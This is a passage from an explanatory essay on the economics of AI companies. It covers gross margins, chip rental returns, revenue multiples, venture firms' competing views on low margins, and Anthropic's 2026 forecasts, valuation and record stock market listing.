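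Doximity's operating margin fell much further, from 40% to 33%, but nearly all of the fall came from stock-based pay, which rose from 12.7% of revenue to 18.9%. Some of the new shares may have gone to people hired to build AI products, but computing costs were a minor factor that year. They may have become a larger one since. Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity bets big on hospital adoption of enterprise AI* reports that net income in the quarter to June 2026 dropped to $24 million from $53 million as the company spent more on technology.

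Companies that want to be open about AI costs may still record them in different places. In *Between Headlines and Numbers*, accounting researcher Olga Usvyatsky (2026) explains that one company may book tokens as cost of revenue, another as administration and a third as research. Usvyatsky gives the example of Meta. Press reports put its 2026 spending on employees' use of AI in the billions of dollars, but its accounts give no separate figure. For financial years starting after 15 December 2026, a new US accounting standard will make companies break down their expenses further. Usvyatsky expects this to help little with AI costs, because the standard's categories include pay, inventory and depreciation but not tokens.

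Regulators have also turned to the cost of building data centres. Usvyatsky reports that the SEC asked Oracle, a software company that rents out computing capacity, to explain a 209% rise in capital spending. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026) reports that Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, called in May 2026 for clear disclosure of how companies finance AI data centres.

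### Renting out chips, and the Amazon precedent

Investors who accept that AI will never have software's gross margins often point to Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, which earns a great deal of money renting out expensive machines in competition with Google and Microsoft. Tunguz puts its operating margin at between 25% and 38% from 2015 to 2025 and says it rose again in the most recent quarters, although the chips AWS rents out are much like those available elsewhere. He credits the scale of its capital spending, which few rivals can afford to match.

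By the same account, the median gross margin of 69 listed software companies was 76%, but their median net margin was −0.9%. They typically spent 40% to 60% of revenue on sales and marketing and another 15% to 25% on research. A company can therefore earn more with an ordinary gross margin and low selling costs than with a software-like gross margin and a large sales force. (The sector average from NYU Stern, an operating margin of 33%, looks much healthier, probably because Microsoft and a few other giants dominate it.)

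Judging by the rental prices reported earlier, renting out AI chips could earn a similar return. At $2.74 an hour for an H100 that costs a large cloud company $1.17 an hour to own and run, the owner keeps 57% of the rent if customers rent the chip all the time and 47% if they rent it 80% of the time. If the owner also spent about 16% of revenue on operating expenses, as Microsoft's Azure segment did, its operating margin at 80% use would be 31%, in the middle of Amazon's range. The estimate depends on chips staying scarce and lasting as long as their owners assume. If the rent fell to $2 an hour, the operating margin would be about 11%.

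Amazon won in cloud computing, and anyone who had chosen a cloud provider at random in 2006, when AWS began, would probably have done worse. Competition in AI capacity is also more expensive. Herrera reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. If demand falls short, idle chips at several very large companies could set off a price war.

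The precedent fits chip owners better than the model developers who pay them. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. If AWS earned its usual operating margin on $110 billion, Amazon would make an operating profit of $28 billion to $42 billion.

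## Valuations: the margins that investors paid for

Whether a 50% gross margin disappoints an investor depends on the price they paid. Young companies often have no profit, so investors usually express the price as a revenue multiple, which is the company's value divided by its annual revenue. The multiple doesn't account for the cost of earning that revenue, so 10 times revenue can be a fair price for one company and far too much for another.

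### From gross margin to a price

Take a software company with $100 million of revenue and a gross margin of 80%. Investors who value it at 10 times revenue, or $1 billion, pay 12.5 times its gross profit of $80 million. An AI company with the same revenue and a 50% margin has a gross profit of $50 million. At 12.5 times gross profit it is worth $625 million, or 6.25 times revenue. In general,

revenue multiple = gross profit multiple × gross margin

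The table applies a gross profit multiple of 12.5 to margins from the surveys.

| Gross margin | Where it occurs | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | a good subscription software company | 10 |
| 60% | Bessemer's Shooting Stars | 7.5 |
| 45% | the average AI product in 2025 | 5.6 |
| 25% | Bessemer's Supernovas | 3.1 |

An investor who paid 10 times revenue for a Supernova paid 40 times its gross profit.

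This conversion assumes that operating expenses take the same share of gross profit at both companies. If the software company spends $50 million on research, sales and administration, it keeps $30 million as operating profit. The AI company would have to keep those expenses to about $31 million for its lower price to be fair. If it also spends $50 million, it keeps nothing, and even 6.25 times revenue is too much. But if it can win customers without a sales force and spends only $20 million, it also keeps $30 million and is worth the same price as the software company.

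### What growth is worth

Investors pay for future gross profit, so faster growth can make up for a lower margin. If the software company grows 20% a year and the AI company 60%, their gross profits after two years are $115 million and $128 million. If both then grow at the same rate, a buyer could reasonably have paid 11 times revenue for the AI company at the start, slightly more than for the software company.

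A startup can grow so fast that its margin hardly matters. In a hypothetical case, investors pay $2 billion for a startup with $100 million in revenue and a 30% gross margin. The table divides that price by the startup's gross profit three years later.

| | Revenue triples | Revenue grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Margin stays at 30% | 22 times | 6.7 times |
| Margin rises to 70% | 9.5 times | 2.9 times |

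If revenue triples, the investors have paid well over the software price of 12.5 unless the margin rises, but if revenue grows tenfold, they have paid less than that at either margin. Some companies do grow that fast. Patience (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December. A price of 100 times revenue in January would have equaled 8.7 times revenue by the end of the year.

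However, margin and growth are linked, because a startup can grow faster by charging too little. If it later raises its price to cover its costs, some of the customers it gained will leave. It also has to fund its losses in the meantime. If it does so by issuing one new share for every four existing ones, its earlier investors are left with 80% of the stake they had.

### Did early investors overlook the cost difference?

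Investors could have read about the difference in February 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, when Casado and Bornstein wrote that AI companies often had gross margins of 50% to 60%, against 60% to 80% or more for comparable software. Their evidence was thin, since the AI figures came from interviews with several founders. If investors paid the same multiple of gross profit for both kinds of company, the discount on an AI company relative to a software company with the same revenue would range from nothing, if both had 60% margins, to 37.5%, if the margins were 50% and 80%.

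They also warned that early private funding could hide the problem for a while, because some investors cared more about growth than profit. They advised founders to measure their real variable costs instead of leaving them in the research budget, and to make conservative assumptions when raising money.

Investors kept questioning AI companies' gross margins, judging by how venture firms responded. Around 2024, Bain Capital Ventures told founders of AI companies to "Cry BS!" if an investor or board member pressed them to raise their gross margin. By 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, which had published the 2020 warning, was complaining that criticism of AI margins often came from investors.

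Investors who knew about the gap did not necessarily pay less because of it. A direct test would compare each startup's price with its margin, but private companies rarely published margins between 2021 and 2024. The indirect evidence suggests that expected growth mattered more than margins. Bain Capital Ventures wrote that financing was "pretty cheap" for companies that venture investors saw as AI winners, and advised them to raise money, spend it and optimise later.

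Better data exist for 2026. In June, PitchBook compared the prices of four large private companies with their run-rate revenue.

| Company | Value | Run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965bn | $47bn | 20.5 |
| Databricks | $134bn | $5.4bn | 24.8 |
| OpenAI | $852bn | $25bn–$33bn | 26–34 |
| xAI | $250bn | $3.2bn | 78 |

If investors had adjusted for margin, OpenAI should have had a lower revenue multiple than Anthropic. PitchBook put Anthropic's gross margin at about 44%, while Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's was about 30% during the months when GPT-5 was its flagship model. On those margins, investors paid about 47 times gross profit for Anthropic and 87 to 113 times for OpenAI. PitchBook, which also rated Anthropic as the better business, concluded that one of the two prices was wrong.

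The comparison has weaknesses. Investors agreed the prices at different times, and the figure for xAI comes from its merger with SpaceX, not from a sale of shares. Anthropic also counts everything customers spend on its products through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI, according to Patience, counts only its own share of about 20 cents per dollar. On $10 billion of these sales, Anthropic would report $10 billion and OpenAI $2 billion. OpenAI's multiple would then be higher even if investors valued the customers' spending equally. Its margin on those sales could also be very high if the partner pays for the computing.

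Databricks, which sells data software, is a useful comparison because PitchBook describes it as already generating cash. If its gross margin is 75%, investors paid 33 times gross profit for it. They paid less per dollar of revenue for Anthropic but more per dollar of gross profit, which makes sense if they noticed that Anthropic had a lower margin and expected it to grow faster. This suggests that investors did not simply overlook the cost difference, though they may have been too optimistic about how quickly it would close.

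### Why the gap might last

The argument that the gap will last starts with costs that grow with use. Casado and Bornstein reported that AI companies often spent 25% or more of revenue on cloud services, and many spent another 10% to 15% on cleaning and labelling data. A company that spends this much and counts both as costs of revenue has a gross margin of at most 60% to 65%, before paying for customer support.

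They also argued that these costs are linked. Either a model or a person must answer each request, so a company that cuts its human support usually needs more computing. In the AI products they examined, up to 40% to 50% of the intended functions lay in rare cases, since customers can type almost anything. Rare cases are expensive because each needs new data or human attention but serves few customers, and new customers tend to bring new rare cases.

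Casado and Bornstein's strongest argument concerns prices. They thought AI companies had a weaker hold on their customers than software companies do, since many competitors can obtain similar models and the data often belongs to the customers. If so, cheaper computing doesn't help AI companies for long, because competitors pass the savings on to customers. Later price records fit this argument.

One cause of low margins that Casado and Bornstein identified in 2020 has since weakened. Many AI startups then trained a separate model for each customer, and Casado and Bornstein saw much lower costs at startups whose customers could share one model. Large language models serve every customer with the same parameters. Yet the executives in ICONIQ's surveys reported an average margin of 45% for 2025, below the range in the 2020 essay. The surveys cover different companies and newer products, so they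 don't prove that margins fell, but they provide no evidence that the gap with conventional software closed by itself in five years.

Andreessen Horowitz said in the same essay that it had invested in AI and would keep investing heavily. A warning about margins could lower the value of the stakes it already owned, which makes the essay more credible. But lower prices would also benefit the firm as a buyer, so the warning was not purely against its interest.

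### The case that low margins are temporary

In about August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a defence of application companies with low margins, arguing that a low margin today does not show that a business is unsustainable. Its best argument is that a cheap unlimited plan may lose money but brings in people who later move to plans with limits or persuade their employers to buy a company-wide contract.

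Suppose a startup takes in $20 from individual subscribers who cost $30 to serve, and $80 from business contracts with a 70% margin. Its gross profit is $46 on revenue of $100. If the business contracts triple while the individual plan stays the same size, gross profit rises to $158 on revenue of $260. The margin rises from 46% to 61% without the company cutting the cost of any request. An investor who turned the company down because of its 46% margin would have missed this improvement.

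a16z adds several ways to cut costs:

- A small minority of users often causes most of the cost, and companies that limited the top 5% usually lost little revenue.
- Sellers can route easy requests to cheaper models.
- They can add profitable services such as hosting, as Replit did.
- They can use data from their own products to train models. A coding application can see whether a programmer kept the generated code, while the developer that supplied the model usually cannot.

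a16z also thinks that model developers cannot hold their customers to high prices. It describes a large movement of programmers from Claude to GPT-5 within weeks, and reports that the cost of inference fell between 10-fold and more than 100-fold in 18 months. It concedes that cheaper inference does not automatically raise an application company's margin, since newer leading models usually cost more than the ones they replace.

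Easy switching between models helps application companies at the expense of model developers. If users move to a new model within weeks, an application company can bargain with its suppliers, but each developer has to cut prices or keep paying for better models. The margin gap could then close for application companies but not for developers. Switching can also hurt application companies, because customers can leave a coding tool as easily as the tool can change models.

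a16z supports its case with companies that critics once dismissed for low margins, including Amazon, Netflix, Uber and DoorDash. This is weak evidence, since it lists only companies that survived. To know how often low early margins recover, one would also have to count those that ran out of money. The firm accepts that low margins will sometimes be fatal and that "systemically low or negative margin businesses should be valued accordingly."

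a16z invests in AI applications, so it gains when other investors pay more for companies with low margins. But it was already investing in AI in 2020, so that interest does not explain why its emphasis changed. The change may be partly because the two articles describe different businesses. The earlier one covered startups that trained their own models and relied on human reviewers, while the later one covered companies that buy answers from a model developer.

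### Is gross margin the wrong measure?

Bain Capital Ventures goes further and advises founders not to optimise for gross margin too early, mainly because the price of computing changes too fast for current margins to predict future ones. In December 2023 the French developer Mistral released a model at $2 per million tokens. Within days, competing hosts cut the price of the same model to $0.24. Bain Capital Ventures calculates that such a fall could raise an application company's gross margin from 60% to 78%.

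That example works if computing makes up about half of the cost of revenue. A company with $100 of revenue and $40 of costs, of which $20.50 is computing, would save $18. Its gross profit would rise from $60 to $78 if it kept its prices the same. If competition forced it to pass the whole $18 on to customers, its revenue would be $82 and its costs $22. The margin would still rise, to 73%, but gross profit would remain $60, so the higher margin would be no reason to pay more for the company.

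Bain Capital Ventures also defends spending on people. Some startups pay experts to check the product's output, which lowers the margin now but creates data that rivals lack. The firm would treat this spending as an investment if the data is valuable and hard to copy, and if the human work per unit falls over time. If the human work doesn't fall, the startup is partly a services business, and its low margin will last.

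This is mostly an argument about timing. Bain Capital Ventures agrees that gross margin matters once a company is large, so its view is close to a16z's. It also invests in startups, and founders who follow its advice will need more money from investors for longer, which suits a firm that wants to invest in the companies it considers winners.

A more fundamental objection, which also applies to large companies, is that shareholders can only receive the cash left after every cost, and gross margin leaves out most costs. By gross margin, Amazon's cloud unit would probably rank below the median software company in Tunguz's sample, although the cloud unit is far more profitable. Gross margin can also overstate a model developer's profitability, because it may leave out the cost of training the next model. On this view, investors should look at free cash flow and at how much new capital a company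 needs to keep growing.

A fast-growing company may have no free cash flow, or may have some only because customers or lenders paid early. Investors then have to forecast it, and gross margin is the upper limit on what they can reasonably forecast.

### Forecasts given to investors

Anthropic's forecasts were too high on margin in 2025 and too low on revenue in 2026. It reportedly cut its forecast of 2025 gross margin from 50% to 40%. On that year's revenue of $4.6 billion, ten points of margin is about $460 million of gross profit. The accounts don't give a gross margin, so we can't tell from them which forecast was closer. Anthropic spent about $7.4 billion on compute that year, so a 40% margin would mean that at least $4.6 billion of it went to training and other work outside the cost of revenue.

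| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2026: second-quarter revenue of $10.9bn, operating profit of $559m before stock-based pay | $11.6bn, adjusted operating profit of about $2.2bn |
| PitchBook, June 2026: full-year revenue of $35bn–$44bn | $33.2bn in the first nine months |
| SemiAnalysis, July 2026: third-quarter profit above $1bn | operating loss of $567m, adjusted profit of about $2.5bn |
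| Anthropic: revenue of $70bn and a gross margin of 77% by 2028 | third-quarter 2026 revenue equal to $67.8bn a year |

PitchBook's full-year forecast was too low unless revenue collapses in the fourth quarter. At the third-quarter rate, 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion. SemiAnalysis's *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) made a forecast in its title that was right on the adjusted measure but wrong under standard accounting. It also described a $6 trillion valuation for Anthropic as a "base-case possibility". SemiAnalysis sells its financial models to investors, and a bold forecast attracts attention.

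The 2028 projection is the most useful one for judging whether investors should expect software-like margins. Patience reports that Anthropic gave it to investors while raising money, and that it showed gross margin rising from about 50% to 77% and cash flow reaching $17 billion. Revenue reached the projected level about two years early. Whether the margin has too depends on what the 77% measures. If it is the margin on serving customers, the 85% figure that SemiAnalysis analysts gave in October suggests that Anthropic may already be there, or close after paying the cloud companies' fees. If it is what remains after all compute costs, Anthropic needs $4.35 of revenue for every dollar of compute, and in the third quarter it had $1.72.

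Unexpected growth can lower a company's margin, as it did when Anthropic rented expensive chips at short notice in the third quarter. The same growth can cause a company to beat its revenue forecast and miss its margin forecast.

### What a $965 billion Anthropic required

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* lists Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital as the lead investors. On 9 June PitchBook, which sells data and research to investors, worked out what kind of business would justify that price.

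PitchBook assumed that shareholders want a return of 12% a year and that Anthropic's free cash flow will grow 3% a year after 2030. A steadily growing stream of cash is worth next year's amount divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. If F is free cash flow in 2030, the value in mid-2026 is

value = F × 1.03 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) ÷ 1.12⁴ ≈ 7.3 × F

The last division discounts the result by four years at the 12% return. For a value of $965 billion, F must be about $133 billion, which is within PitchBook's range of $120 billion to $135 billion. PitchBook estimates that a mature company with a gross margin of 40% to 50% could turn 30% to 35% of its revenue into free cash flow. At those rates, PitchBook's range requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, about seven to nine times the $50 billion a year that Anthropic expected to reach by the end of June.

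| Scenario | Gross margin | Cash flow margin | 2030 revenue | Value | Compared with $965bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | below 35% | 15–20% | $150bn–$200bn | $180bn–$290bn | 70–81% lower |
| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | $250bn–$350bn | $550bn–$875bn | 9–43% lower |
| Price paid in May | 40–50% | 30–35% | $345bn–$450bn | $965bn | – |
| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | $400bn–$500bn | $1,150bn–$1,650bn | 21–70% higher |

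Below a 35% gross margin, Anthropic would have been worth 70% to 81% less than investors paid in May. PitchBook adds that if other costs did not shrink as a share of revenue either, its value would fall below $150 billion.

The bear case does not isolate the effect of margin, though, because it lowers revenue as well. If Anthropic reached the revenue that the May price required but turned only 15% to 20% of it into cash, the same formula gives a value of about $375 billion to $655 billion, or 32% to 61% less than the May price. If it kept the higher cash flow margin but reached only $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, it would be worth about $325 billion to $510 billion, or 47% to 66% less. By this formula, disappointing growth would lower the value at least as much as a disappointing margin. The base case value is also below the May price, even though it uses the margins that price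 required.

PitchBook acknowledges that treating 2030 as the end of fast growth is conservative. If free cash flow grew 5% a year after that instead of 3%, the May price would require only about $101 billion in 2030.

In June PitchBook called the third quarter the real test of Anthropic's margin, because the company's discount on SpaceX's chips was due to end in July. Anthropic kept 42% of its revenue after compute costs that quarter, down from 52% in the second. That is within the 40% to 50% range needed to justify the May price, but below the 45% at which PitchBook would have become strongly positive. Anthropic met two of PitchBook's other conditions for that view, with run-rate revenue above $65 billion and, if measured by operating profit, a quarterly profit under standard accounting. It also met one of the conditions for a more negative view, because under its prospectus a company owned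 by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

PitchBook's harshest criticism was that Anthropic had used so much capital without generating cash. Mowshowitz points out that by the time of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Dividing its revenue by all the capital it has raised therefore makes it look much less efficient than it is.

### The November 2026 listing

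In August, Anthropic's backers expected it to list at $2 trillion or more, according to *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026). *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the final price, set on 18 November, valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That price was $83 a share, above the first range of $70 to $78. The sale of 980 million shares raised $81 billion, the most in any listing.

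Anthropic's shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on worries about AI (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, 2026). The shares later fell to $73.85, below the offer price, before closing at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026).

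Anthropic's share price reached $122.14 during trading on 3 December, up 9.15%, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reports that the shares closed up 8.3% at a record high, which implies a price of about $121.

The table compares these prices with $67.8 billion, which is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. It also shows the profit Anthropic would need to match the average price-to-earnings ratio in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. Gerut gives that average as 34 times the past year's earnings and 25 times the next year's.

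| Date | Share price | Value | Revenue multiple | Yearly profit implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83 | $1.50tn | 22 | $44bn–$60bn |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75tn | 26 | $51bn–$70bn |
| Late November, low | $73.85 | $1.33tn | 20 | $39bn–$53bn |
| 3 December, close | about $121 | $2.18tn | 32 | $64bn–$87bn |

The multiple depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. At the offer price, it was 42 times revenue for the twelve months to September and 19 times Sacra's estimate of run-rate revenue at the end of October. At 22 times revenue, buyers paid about 26 times gross profit if the right margin is 85%, and about 53 times if it is the 42% left after all compute costs. To bring the multiple down to the 12.5 in the software example, Anthropic would need to roughly double its gross profit at the higher margin or quadruple it at the lower one. At the third quarter's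 growth rate of 47%, revenue would double in two quarters and quadruple in four. But growth had already slowed from 144% the quarter before.

A yearly profit of $60 billion would nearly equal Anthropic's present revenue. The revenue needed to earn that profit depends on the operating margin. The table assumes the 21% US federal tax rate on company profits.

| Operating margin | Revenue needed for $60bn of profit | Compared with the third-quarter rate |
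|---|---|---|
| 15%, Anthropic's adjusted figure for the third quarter | $506bn | 7.5 times |
| 30% | $253bn | 3.7 times |
| 45% | $169bn | 2.5 times |

Investors do not expect this profit immediately, but waiting raises the amount they need. For a buyer at $83 to earn 12% a year for four years, Anthropic must be worth about $2.4 trillion by late 2030, assuming it issues no new shares. At 25 to 34 times earnings, that requires a profit of $69 billion to $94 billion, similar to the $77.7 billion Amazon earned in its latest financial year. PitchBook's method is much stricter and requires $206 billion of free cash flow in 2030, on revenue of $590 billion to $690 billion. Its figure is so much higher because its assumptions value Anthropic in 2030 at only 11 times its cash flow. An investor who thinks the offer price was reasonable probably expects Anthropic to still be growing quickly in 2030.

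The December price requires about 45% more than the offer price did on either method. The company's value rose by about $850 billion between the late-November low and 3 December. It published no new quarterly accounts in that time, so news about margins cannot explain the rise. The German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 could lift the shares further, since funds that track the index will have to buy them. The offering also included only about 5% of the shares, so trading in a small part of the company sets the price for all of it.

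Market values in the press can differ even at the same share price. On 3 December, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), from the financial site 东方财富网, reported a market value of $1.57 trillion at $118.855 a share. That works out to 13.2 billion shares, compared with about 18 billion from ABC News's figures. The lower count probably leaves out some classes of shares, such as the non-voting ones that Anthropic issued mainly to business partners. An investor who used the lower count would calculate a revenue multiple of 23 instead of 32.

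The high price benefits investors who also do business with Anthropic. Gerut reports that Amazon's second-quarter results included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income outside its normal operations, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. If Anthropic's margins are lower than expected, Amazon could lose some of these gains and some of Anthropic's future spending on computing capacity.

OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and its prospectus could change what investors will pay for Anthropic. PitchBook considers a case in which Anthropic's margin is 44% and OpenAI's turns out to be 25%. Investors might pay more for Anthropic as the better business, or they might conclude that the normal margin for a model developer is between the two and that Anthropic's will fall towards it.
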